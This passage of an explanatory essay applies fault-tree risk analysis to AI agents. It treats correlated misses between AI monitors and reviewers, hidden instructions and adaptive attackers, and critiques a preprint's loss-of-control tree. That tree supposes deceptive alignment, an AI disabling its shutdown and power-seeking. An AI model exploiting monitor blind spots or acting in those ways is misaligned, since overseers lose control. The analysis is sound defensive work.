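If the second monitor's misses are independent too, all three checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 of attempts, and the probability of a release falls by 60 percent, from 0.0131 to 0.0053. If the second monitor misses 60 percent of what the first one misses (a β of about 0.58), all three checks miss 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012 of attempts, and the probability falls by only 27 percent, to 0.0096.

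Halving the first monitor's miss rate would cut the risk by 33 percent. At the same price, this would be a better purchase than the overlapping second monitor but much worse than the independent one. To choose between improving the first monitor and adding a second, the company needs to know how much the two monitors' misses overlap, which it can't work out from the second monitor's own miss rate.

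### Programs written to fail independently

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. To protect against programming errors, some proposed running several separately written versions of a program and accepting the majority answer. Airbus used two versions in the wing-flap controls of its A310. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

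Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version first had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently, and eight failed together on two cases.

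About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson suspected that the harder parts of a problem lead different people to the same mistake. These parts resemble the hard attempts in the earlier table. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and did not reject the use of multiple versions, but supporters of the method objected so strongly that the two published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

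*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of the 48 programs that passed the first tests, two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. Many used the wrong circle in a geometric test, a mistake that appeared across different agents and programming languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three. But one very poor program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program.

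### Correlated errors between language models

Researchers usually describe the overlap between two models by the correlation of their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects it to the chance that both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

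A joint miss rate of 0.05 for the monitor and the reviewer corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, so even a modest-sounding correlation is enough to double the risk.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether fixed statements were true, and recorded when two models accepted the same false one. This is similar to two monitors approving the same bad export. The average correlation was 0.25 for the models' direct yes-or-no answers and 0.28 for one kind of probe, a simple classifier that reads a verdict from a model's internal activity.

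Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a higher value, 0.39, for nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Applied to two monitors that each miss 10 percent of attempts, these correlations would give:

| Correlation between the monitors' misses | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second repeats | Cut in risk from the second monitor |
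|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 60% |
| 0.25 (Gorbett and colleagues) | 33% | 45% |
| 0.39 (Kohli) | 45% | 36% |
| 0.56 (the example above) | 60% | 27% |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 0% |

The 60 percent overlap in the example is therefore somewhat pessimistic but plausible. In the tests with probes, the less accurate model of a pair made, on average, 57 to 61 percent of the same errors as the better one. Those models were wrong more often than the example's monitors, which alone makes their errors more likely to coincide.

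Kohli's result also shows how quickly extra checkers stop adding information. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ, the number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), or about 2.2 for the nine judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. The judges were scored against the majority view of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

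Majority-vote results can understate how useful a second monitor is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A company that blocks an export when any monitor objects can use a single correct answer that a majority vote would discard. This rule also produces more false alarms, which take up the reviewer's time.

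Another widely reported figure is of little use for estimating how often monitors fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent by chance. The figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. A monitor that can only approve or block has just one way to miss an attempt, so the equivalent figure for two such monitors would always be 100 percent.

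More relevantly, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across companies, so the overlap may grow as monitors improve. Models that graded other models' answers also overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. This is a reason not to build the monitor on the same model as the agent, because the monitor may then accept the agent's errors.

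Buying from a different company helps less than one might hope. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so the company would learn more by testing the pair it intends to buy than by comparing the suppliers.

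With three or more models, correlations between pairs can also understate the risk that all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that on open-ended tasks such as mathematics and coding, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as expected from the pairwise correlations. Errors may overlap even more in numerical forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, which is a reason for caution when using several models as simulated experts.

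None of these studies tested monitors that watch an agent at work. Spotting a data release that someone has tried to disguise is a different task from judging a legal question or a factual statement, and the overlap could be larger or smaller for that task. The studies give good reason not to assume independence, but they don't provide an estimate of how often such monitors would fail together.

The company can measure how often its reviewer misses attempts that the monitor has already missed. If the monitor approves 30 of 300 planted attempts, testers can pass those 30 to the reviewer. If the reviewer approves 15, the conditional miss rate is 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 33 to 67 percent. The interval is wide, but it excludes the 20 percent in the original tree. This test is practical because a monitor that misses one attempt in ten fails often enough to provide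 cases for the reviewer. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail.

### Attackers who respond to the defences

Planted attempts cannot show how attackers will behave once the company has improved its checks. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the probability of an attack is not a fixed input because attackers, unlike earthquakes, can study the defences and choose another target. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, which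 makes the ranking wrong.

The problem remains if the analysis stays secret. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B 60 percent, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can either reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or reduce the deaths from both to 200,000. An attacker with no further information will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But the attacker may first be able to find out which attack would work. The expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures, are:

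| What the attacker can find out | Defend only B | Defend both partly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work, preferring A if both would | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The original probabilities of success were correct in every row, but the defender mispredicted the attacker's choice, which depends on information the defender doesn't have. Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision, one that limits the loss in the worst case. Here that means defending both, which results in 60,000 more deaths if the attacker learns nothing but 198,000 fewer if the attacker learns everything.

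Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who had defended the usual method by arguing that "all probabilities are conditional on our current state of knowledge", whether they concern terrorists or machines. Probability theory does allow an analyst to estimate the chance of an attack, but the estimate also has to be conditional on the defence, so the analyst needs a new one for each defence under consideration.

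For the support agent, the earlier filter, which blocks half of the hidden instructions, would cut the risk by 27 percent if attackers carried on as before. If the experts expect attackers to try harder, and so give event I a probability of 0.25 with the filter in place instead of 0.15, the risk falls by only 9 percent. Attackers' responses can also help the company, because they may give up if the checks become good enough. A better monitor would then be worth more than its FV indicates, since FV is calculated with all the other probabilities held constant.

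A fuller reply is to model the attacker's choice, which Brown and Cox accept is possible with decision trees or game trees. Suppose that hidden instructions succeed in 4 percent of attacks through email text and 3 percent of those through attachments, and that attackers use whichever works better. One product halves the success rate for email text, while another cuts both rates by 40 percent. If attackers kept using email text, the first product would be better, because it would cut their success rate to 2 percent and the second only to 2.4 percent. But if they can switch to attachments, they still succeed 3 percent of the time against the first product, so the second is the better purchase.

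Such a model needs assumptions about what the attackers want and know, which may be no easier to estimate than the original probability. It is most useful when an attacker has chosen this company as a target. A sender who mails the same hidden instruction to thousands of companies will hardly notice one company's new filter, so a fixed probability is a reasonable approximation in that case. The agent's own errors don't usually change in response to the defences either, although the split exports described earlier are an exception.

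Attackers who learn from their failures can also cause the checks to miss more of the same attempts. If hard attempts rose from a quarter to half of the total in the earlier example, 9.6 percent of attempts would get past both the monitor and the reviewer, up from 4.9 percent, even though neither check had become worse at catching a given kind of attempt.

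## How far expert error changes the ranking

The rankings so far treat the support agent's five probabilities as known. In practice, most of them will be expert estimates, and even a careful panel can be wrong by a factor of two or three. Analysts often defend such rankings by arguing that the order stays the same even if the probabilities are wrong, since experts who are too pessimistic about one failure are probably too pessimistic about the others.

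### When a common bias cancels

In the smoke alarm example, overstating the chance of a fire left the ranking unchanged, but only because both pathways include the fire. A bias that multiplies every estimate by the same factor cancels only between pathways with the same number of events. If every estimate is three times too high, the calculated probability is nine times too high for a pathway with two events and 27 times too high for a pathway with three.

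The support agent's tree has pathways of both lengths, so dividing all five inputs by three changes their order:

| Pathway | Events | As estimated | All inputs divided by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-M-R | 3 | 0.006 | 0.00022 |
| E-M-R | 3 | 0.004 | 0.00015 |
| I-C | 2 | 0.003 | 0.00033 |
| E-C | 2 | 0.002 | 0.00022 |

The FV scores change with them:

| Basic event | FV as estimated | FV, inputs halved | FV, inputs divided by three |
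|---|---|---|---|
| M: monitor misses the attempt | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| R: reviewer misses the attempt | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| I: hidden instruction | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| C: configuration fault | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| E: agent's own error | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The configuration fault moves from fourth place to first. A company that trusted the original estimates would buy a better monitor, even though repairing the configuration would remove 50% more risk.

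Under the tree's formula, M has a higher FV than C exactly when M × R is greater than C. With the estimates as given, M × R is 0.02 and C is 0.01, a ratio of two. Dividing every input by k divides M × R by k² but C by only k, so the order reverses if the estimates are all more than twice their true values. That margin is small compared with the threefold spread in the invented panel in the section on expert elicitation, where the second medians ran from 0.06 to 0.18 after the experts had heard each other's reasons. If the experts have instead set everything too low, correcting the estimates increases M's lead.

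Hidden instructions rank above the agent's own error whenever I is greater than E. Each side of that comparison has one event, so multiplying both estimates by a common factor cannot reverse it. The defence therefore holds for some pairs of failures in the tree but not others, and an analyst can tell which by counting the events on each side.

### Ten experts who count as two

If experts share a bias, averaging their answers will not remove it, however large the panel is.

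Suppose that all the experts' errors have the same variance and that every pair of experts has the same correlation, r, between their errors. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times that of one expert. The panel is therefore worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts, by the same formula that reduced Kohli's nine language-model judges to about two effective votes. The formula goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who describe the resulting upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". For human panels it gives:

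| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts count as 1.8, and no number of experts could count as more than two.

The uncertainty in an estimated probability can be expressed as an error factor, the ratio of its 95th percentile to its median. Suppose ten experts each give an estimate with an error factor of 10, and the analyst averages the logarithms of these estimates. The combined estimate has an error factor of 2.1 if the experts' errors are independent, but 5.5 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would report a fairly precise number that could easily be wrong by enough to change the ranking of the failure pathways.

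Published correlations between experts are high. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite values of 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts, 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models and 0.76 to 0.79 for medical judgements. They also describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, with an average correlation of 0.60. These figures probably overstate how correlated the experts' errors are, because they compare answers, and good forecasters agree partly because their answers are close to the truth. The value of r for errors alone could be much lower, and nobody has measured it for estimates of AI failures.

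Broomell and Budescu also model where the correlation between experts comes from. They treat each expert's estimate as a weighted average of the same pieces of evidence, plus some random noise. The correlation between experts depends most on how strongly the pieces of evidence are correlated with each other. For example, suppose two experts on the monitor both look at the supplier's test results and the record of a similar filter, and these sources have a correlation of 0.5. One expert gives the test results twice the weight of the record, and the other does the reverse. The formula gives their estimates a correlation of 0.93. If the sources were uncorrelated, it would still be 0.8.

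Adding an expert who has seen different evidence improves a panel more than adding one who has seen the same evidence. According to a formula by Robin Hogarth, which Broomell and Budescu reproduce, a panel's accuracy depends as much on the correlation between its members as on their individual accuracy. Accuracy here means the correlation between an expert's estimates and the truth. If two experts each have an accuracy of 0.6 and their correlation with each other is 0.8, their combined accuracy is 0.63. Replacing one of them with a weaker expert, who has an accuracy of 0.5 but a correlation of only 0.3 with the other, raises the combined accuracy to 0.68. For the monitor, the company might do better with one engineer, one hired attacker and one person who reads the export logs than with three engineers.

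The analyst still needs a value for r. The experts' errors on calibration questions provide some evidence, but ten questions are too few to estimate a correlation well. The alternative is to ask someone to judge it. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found that correlations people stated directly varied less than those derived from other kinds of question, and that averaging the results of several methods can improve the estimates. A judged r is therefore usable as a rough input, and it would be sensible to try a low and a high value.

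### One uncertain number used twice

Inputs can also share errors. The estimates for the monitor and the reviewer may both depend on the same belief about how well attackers can disguise data. If that belief is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Analysts often estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same data. Multiplying the average estimates then gives too low a result. Apostolakis and Kaplan described this effect for fault trees in 1981, and *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains it to users of reactor risk models.

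Suppose two monitors have the same unknown miss rate, which is either 2 percent or 18 percent with equal probability. The average is 10 percent, so multiplying the averages gives a 1 percent chance that both miss an attempt. But if the rate is 2 percent, both miss 0.04 percent of attempts, and if it is 18 percent, both miss 3.24 percent. The average of those two results is 1.64 percent. In general, the mean of a squared uncertain probability exceeds the square of its mean by its variance:

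E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

When two events share the same uncertain lognormal probability, the true mean probability that both occur is exp(σ²) times the product of their means, where σ is the natural logarithm of the error factor divided by 1.645. This ratio is 1.6 for an error factor of 3 and 7.1 for an error factor of 10. Drouin and colleagues work through Apostolakis and Kaplan's figures for two valves, at least one of which has to open. Ignoring the shared uncertainty underestimates the mean probability of failure by a factor of 2.7 and its variance by a factor of about 50.

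This holds even when no physical cause makes the valves fail together. Likewise, the two monitors in the example miss attempts independently once the miss rate is fixed. The shared uncertainty therefore differs from common-cause failure, and Drouin and colleagues warn that accounting for one does not account for the other.

If the tree's values for the support agent are means, and M and R share one lognormal error with an error factor of 3, the mean chance that both checks miss an attempt rises from 0.020 to 0.031. The mean probability of a serious release rises from 0.0131 to 0.0180, although no single estimate has changed. The monitor's share of the mean risk rises from 66 to 76 percent, while the configuration fault's share falls from 33 to 24 percent. An analyst who multiplied the means as usual would therefore underestimate the importance of both checks.

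In large trees, treating related estimates as independent can remove a pathway altogether. Software for reactor models discards minimal cut sets below some minimum frequency, such as one in a billion per year, to keep the list manageable. Drouin and colleagues point out that a cut set whose events share an uncertain probability may fall below that limit only because the software calculated its frequency as if the estimates were independent.

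### The probability that one failure outranks another

Since the estimates are uncertain, the order is too. Borgonovo's *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization* gives a way to measure this, by replacing the single ranking with a table of probabilities that each event ranks above each other event. The analyst takes these steps:

1. Give each basic event a distribution of possible probabilities instead of one value.
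2. Draw a value for every event at random, using the same draw for events that share an estimate.
3. Calculate the importance scores and record which events rank above which.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often each event came out ahead of each other event.

A result near 100 percent means that uncertainty in the estimates hardly affects the order of that pair. A result near 50 percent means that the two events are about equally likely to rank higher. Below 50 percent, the event that ranked higher on the original values usually ranks lower.

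Borgonovo applied the method to a model of a major coolant leak at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, with 44 basic events and 289 minimal cut sets. He gave every basic event an error factor of 10, treated the errors as independent, and made 4,096 draws. No event's place in the FV ranking was certain. The event that ranked first on the original values had a 28 to 46 percent chance of ranking below each of six other events. The ranking gave little guidance from about seventh place down. For example, the eighth-place event ranked above the eleventh in only 49 percent of the draws.

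The RAW ranking was much steadier. The 11 events that tied for first place stayed there in every draw, and the lowest group also kept its place, though the order in the middle was uncertain. RAW depends more on how the tree connects the events than on their probabilities. In the support agent's tree, the configuration fault has a higher RAW than the monitor under almost any estimates, because a permanent fault lets every attempt through, while a permanently blind monitor still leaves the reviewer in place. But RAW's stability doesn't justify using it to rank purchases, because it doesn't measure the benefit of preventing a failure.

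Uncertainty also affected which events passed cut-offs of the kind regulators use. With limits of 0.05 for FV and 10 for RAW, eight events were more likely to belong to a less significant group than to the one their original values put them in. One event had an FV of 0.062 on the original values but fell below 0.05 in 73 percent of the draws. These downward shifts probably occur because lognormal distributions have long upper tails. A few very high draws raise the mean, so the typical draw gives a lower score than the mean values do.

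These results depend on independent errors and on giving every event the same wide error factor, a modeling convention rather than a finding about those components. *Which parameters are important?* (Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena, 2018) analyzed the same reactor model without assuming independence. It ranked the parameters of the input distributions by their effect on the expected frequency of core damage, rather than ranking events by FV. With independent inputs, only the averages mattered. With a correlation of 0.5 between all inputs, the correlations accounted for 57 percent of the total sensitivity, and the most important basic events were different. The level of correlation also changed which of the reactor's two main safety systems mattered more.

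### How sure the support agent's ranking is

For the support agent, the company can calculate the main probabilities without simulation. Suppose each of the five inputs is lognormal, with the tree's value as its median and an error factor of 3. This is close to what the invented panel produced for the monitor, whose pooled median was 0.09 and whose 95th percentile was 0.29. (A lognormal with a median of 0.3 exceeds 1 in about 4 percent of draws, which is impossible for a probability, but capping those draws hardly affects the order.)

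M outranks C when M × R / C is greater than 1. The logarithm of that ratio is normally distributed around ln 2, or 0.69. Each input contributes a standard deviation of ln 3 / 1.645, or 0.67. If the three errors are independent, the total standard deviation is 0.67 × √3, or 1.16. The order reverses when the logarithm falls below 0, which is 0.60 standard deviations below the median, so M has a 73 percent chance of outranking C.

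If the three errors are fully shared, the error in C cancels one of the two errors on the other side. The standard deviation falls to 0.67 and the chance rises to 85 percent. In the remaining 15 percent of cases, every estimate is more than double its true value, the same limit as before.

Other patterns of shared error give other results. The last column shows the error factor of the whole pathway I-M-R:

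| How the errors are related | M outranks C | I outranks E | Error factor of I-M-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73% | 67% | 6.7 |
| Shared by M and R only | 68% | 67% | 12 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between all inputs | 77% | 73% | 15 |
| Correlation of 0.8 between all inputs | 81% | 83% | 22 |
| Fully shared by all inputs | 85% | 100% | 27 |

Error that affects all the inputs makes the ranking more stable but the probabilities less reliable. When all the errors are fully shared, I is 1.5 times E in every draw, so their order is certain. But the probability of pathway I-M-R could be 27 times higher or lower than its median of 0.006, a range from about 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 6. A company could therefore rank the two causes of an attempt correctly without knowing whether the agent was safe enough to use.

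The second row is the most worrying because it is the most realistic. The monitor and the reviewer face the same disguised exports, so one mistaken belief about attackers would affect both estimates. The configuration fault depends on how carefully engineers change the settings, which has little to do with attackers. An error shared by M and R therefore counts twice on only one side of the comparison, which makes the order less certain than independent errors would. Shared errors protect a ranking only if they affect both of the failures being compared.

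The error factor matters at least as much as the correlation. With an error factor of 10, the value from the reactor model, M would have a 61 percent chance of outranking C if the errors were independent and a 69 percent chance if they were fully shared. With an error factor of 2, the chances would be 83 and 95 percent. Most experts give ranges that are too narrow, so a company should probably widen them before calculating these probabilities.

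Better data on one input would make the ranking only slightly more certain. If tests established the monitor's miss rate exactly, and the other errors stayed independent, the chance that M outranks C would rise from 73 to 77 percent, because R and C would be as uncertain as before. Knowing either R or C exactly, instead of the miss rate, would raise the chance by the same amount.

Even when two scores are far apart, their order can be wrong. M's FV is twice C's, but the chance that M belongs above C is about three in four. The score for hidden instructions (I) is closer to M's, and if the errors are independent, M's chance of outranking I is only a little over 60 percent.

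### Intervals and fuzzy numbers

To calculate any of these percentages, the analyst has to choose a distribution and decide how the errors are related. Some experts would rather give only a lowest and a highest plausible value, without saying which values in between are more likely. The analyst can then calculate with the intervals directly.

Raising the probability of any basic event in an ordinary fault tree never lowers the probability of the top event, so the top event's range is simple to find. Setting every input to its lowest value gives the lower limit, and setting every input to its highest value gives the upper limit. If each of the support agent's inputs could be up to three times lower or higher than its estimate, the probability of a serious release in a year would lie between 0.0009 and 0.20.

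Finding the range of FV takes more care because FV rises with some inputs and falls with others. The monitor's FV is lowest when both checks are very good and configuration faults are common, and highest in the opposite case. Trying these combinations gives a range of 0.07 to 0.98 for the monitor and 0.01 to 0.93 for the configuration fault. These ranges are too wide to determine which of the two ranks higher.

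That answer is less informative than 73 percent, but it does not depend on a lognormal shape or an assumed correlation. When intervals do settle an order, it holds for any combination of errors within them. For M to rank above C in all cases, the lowest possible value of M × R has to exceed the highest possible value of C, which requires each of the three estimates to be right to within a factor of 1.26. The company could probably measure the monitor's miss rate that precisely, but probably not the chance of a configuration fault.

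*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) gives a rigorous basis for fault trees that use fuzzy numbers in place of intervals. A fuzzy number assigns each possible value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which one can read as how much the expert trusts that value. For the monitor's miss rate, the membership might be 1 at 0.1 and fall linearly to 0 at 0.033 and 0.3. An ordinary interval is the special case in which every value inside it has a membership of 1.

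The calculation uses slices called alpha-cuts. An alpha-cut contains all the values whose membership is at least some level, alpha, so for the usual fuzzy numbers it is an interval. The analyst picks a level, takes that interval for each input, and calculates the tree once with all the lower ends and once with all the upper ends. Repeating this at several levels builds up the fuzzy result. Dang and colleagues prove that any existing algorithm for the top event's probability can be used in this way, so a company would not need new software. If all five of the support agent's inputs have the triangular shape just described for the monitor, the results are:

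| Membership of at least | Lowest probability of a release | Highest probability of a release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0131 | 0.0131 |
| 0.5 | 0.0048 | 0.075 |
| 0 (the full interval) | 0.0009 | 0.20 |

Dang and colleagues argue that such a result gives a fuller picture than a single value or an interval. In one of their test cases, symmetric inputs produced a clearly lopsided result, and an interval's endpoints would not have shown that lopsidedness.

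The company can use the same slices to test how far the estimates can drift from the experts' best guesses before a ranking is in doubt. M stays above C for every combination of values with a membership of at least about 0.78, but below that level some combinations reverse the order.

A membership of 0.78 does not mean that such a drift has a 78 percent probability, and memberships combine by different rules from probabilities. A combination of input values takes the lowest of their memberships, so three values with membership 0.5 together still have membership 0.5, whereas three independent events with probability 0.5 have a joint probability of only 0.125. Fuzzy numbers also cannot represent a correlation of 0.5 or 0.8, because each slice allows every combination of values within it.

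For a choice between two purchases, a fuzzy tree therefore adds little to the simpler test of asking by what factor the estimates would have to be wrong to reverse the order. It is mainly useful when experts can say which values they find more plausible but refuse to state percentiles. If the experts are willing to give percentiles, a company would learn more by calculating the probability of each rank order, first with independent errors and then with each kind of shared error it considers realistic. If M outranks C in 68 percent of cases under one assumption and 85 percent under another, the company knows that the evidence favors M and how much its confidence depends on what it assumes about its experts.

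## What published AI risk models show about ranking

The support agent's numbers are invented, so they can illustrate how a ranking might go wrong but not how reliable real rankings are. Published AI risk models offer some evidence of that reliability. The easiest to check is a June 2026 preprint that estimates the probability of humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. It covers a future scenario rather than a deployed system, but its core is a fault tree, and it includes a full table of inputs, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

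### A fault tree for loss of human control

The tree has six threats, each with two or three safeguards. A threat leads to loss of control only if all its safeguards fail. The model therefore multiplies the chance of each threat by the failure probabilities of its safeguards, then adds up the six results. In this table, the inputs come from the preprint and the last two columns are new calculations:

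| Threat | Chance by 2070 | Safeguards, with the chance that each fails | Pathway probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment: the AI only pretends to share its developers' goals | 0.20 | Corrigibility training 0.60, interpretability and monitoring 0.50, scalable alignment 0.45 | 0.0270 | 21.7% |
| Misuse: people turn an obedient AI into a weapon | 0.10 | Access control 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 0.0248 | 19.9% |
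| Shutdown failure: the AI disables its off switch | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, redundant kill switches 0.60, compute controls 0.40 | 0.0218 | 17.6% |
| Power-seeking: the AI accumulates resources | 0.18 | Red-team testing 0.50, international governance 0.55, compute controls 0.40 | 0.0198 | 15.9% |
| Self-improvement: the AI rapidly makes itself more capable | 0.15 | Sandboxing 0.60, compute controls 0.40, scalable alignment 0.45 | 0.0162 | 13.0% |
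| Value lock-in: nobody can correct the AI's goals any more | 0.12 | Value-update protocols 0.55, interpretability and monitoring 0.50, scalable alignment 0.45 | 0.0149 | 11.9% |
| Total | | | 0.1244 | 100% |

Corrigibility training teaches an AI to accept correction, scalable alignment methods keep it on task as it grows more capable, and compute controls limit the computing power available to it.

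The total is 12.4 percent. The preprint reports a simulation that draws each input at random from a range, which gives a median of 12.8 percent and a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. The median is slightly higher than the total because several of the ranges for the threats extend further up than down.

These figures look more precise than their sources allow. The inputs come from books, reports and surveys, not from experts answering questions about this model. For 12 of the 23 inputs behind the top event, the notes include "no direct quote" and list the texts used to infer a value. For example, the 60 percent failure rate for sandboxing (isolating the AI from outside systems) rests largely on informal role-playing experiments in which a person playing an AI often persuaded a human guard to let it out. The 18 percent chance of power-seeking comes from a survey whose median estimate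 for human extinction was 5 percent, with no calculation connecting the two numbers.

Several of the notes also cite overall estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe, such as 1 in 10. Agreement with expert estimates, which the preprint presents as a point in its favour, is weak support when some of the same estimates helped to set the inputs.

### Which threats and safeguards rank first

From here to the end of the discussion of the preprint's interval, any results not attributed to the preprint are also new calculations from its table.

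Deceptive alignment ranks first among the threats and misuse second, but their order is uncertain. Misuse has only two safeguards, so its pathway contains three events, while every other pathway contains four. As in the support agent's tree, a bias shared by all the estimates affects pathways of different lengths by different amounts. If every input were 10 percent too high, correcting them would put misuse first. Even without a shared bias, deceptive alignment ranks above misuse in only about 70 percent of random draws from the preprint's ranges.

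A government or company would mainly want to know which safeguard to improve. Several safeguards appear under more than one threat, so their importance is easy to underestimate. Scalable alignment occupies three rows of the preprint's table. Counted as one safeguard, it has an FV of 47 percent, the highest in the tree, but no row would exceed 22 percent if each counted as a separate basic event. Compute controls have an FV of 46 percent.

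The preprint uses a different measure. It moves a group of related inputs to the low or high end of their ranges and records how much the total changes. It does this for the six threats together and for four groups of safeguards, but not for compute controls or for interpretability and monitoring. Repeating the test for the two missing groups gives the following comparison:

| Safeguard | FV | Change in the total when the safeguard moves to either end of its range |
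|---|---|---|
| Scalable alignment | 47% | 10.5% (preprint) |
| Compute controls | 46% | 11.5% (new) |
| International governance | 36% | 5–6% (preprint) |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 34% | 7% (new) |
| Access control | 20% | 4% (preprint) |
| Hardware failsafe and kill switches together | 18% | 5–6% (preprint) |

In the preprint's sensitivity test, scalable alignment is the most influential safeguard. The test omitted compute controls, which would have ranked first by a small margin. The preprint recommends treaties on computing power, but its sensitivity results don't show that these would matter as much as alignment research.

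The two columns rank some safeguards differently because the change in the last column depends both on FV and on how wide a range the preprint gave the safeguard relative to its central value. All the safeguards here have a range of 0.1 either way, which is a quarter of the value for compute controls but less than a fifth of the value for governance. A safeguard can move up this list only because its estimate is less certain. The threats as a group have by far the largest effect in the preprint's test, moving the total from 12.8 percent to 8.2 or 17.9 percent. This result is of little use for setting priorities, since every pathway begins with a threat and the test changes all six threats at once.

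### If the safeguards fail together

The preprint assumes that safeguards fail independently and acknowledges that this may understate the risk. At the opposite extreme, whenever a threat's most reliable safeguard fails, the others fail too, so the chance that they all fail equals the lowest of their failure probabilities. For deceptive alignment, that chance rises from 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.135 to 0.45.

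| Threat | Independent safeguards | Rank | Safeguards fail together | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | 2.7% | 1 | 9.0% | 1 |
| Misuse | 2.5% | 2 | 4.5% | 6 |
| Shutdown failure | 2.2% | 3 | 5.6% | 4 |
| Power-seeking | 2.0% | 4 | 7.2% | 2 |
| Self-improvement | 1.6% | 5 | 6.0% | 3 |
| Value lock-in | 1.5% | 6 | 5.4% | 5 |
| Total | 12.4% | | 37.7% | |

Without the assumption that safeguards fail independently, the total triples and misuse falls from second place to last. Misuse has only two safeguards, so dropping the assumption raises its estimated probability the least.

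The true overlap is probably between these extremes, and it would affect how much each improvement reduces risk as well as the order of the threats. If the safeguards always failed together, improving the weaker ones would often achieve nothing. Lowering the failure rate of corrigibility training from 60 to 50 percent would leave the risk from deceptive alignment unchanged, because scalable alignment already fails less often than that and would still determine the pathway's risk. With independent safeguards, the same improvement would cut that risk by a sixth. When safeguards fail together, FV can't be scaled down for partial improvements, although it could be in the support agent's original tree.

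### Why the interval is so narrow

An interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent is surprisingly narrow for an event without precedent. The inputs are much less certain; the chance of misuse, for example, ranges from 5 to 15 percent. The interval is narrow because the simulation draws all 23 inputs independently, so in almost every run some are high and others are low, and their errors largely cancel.

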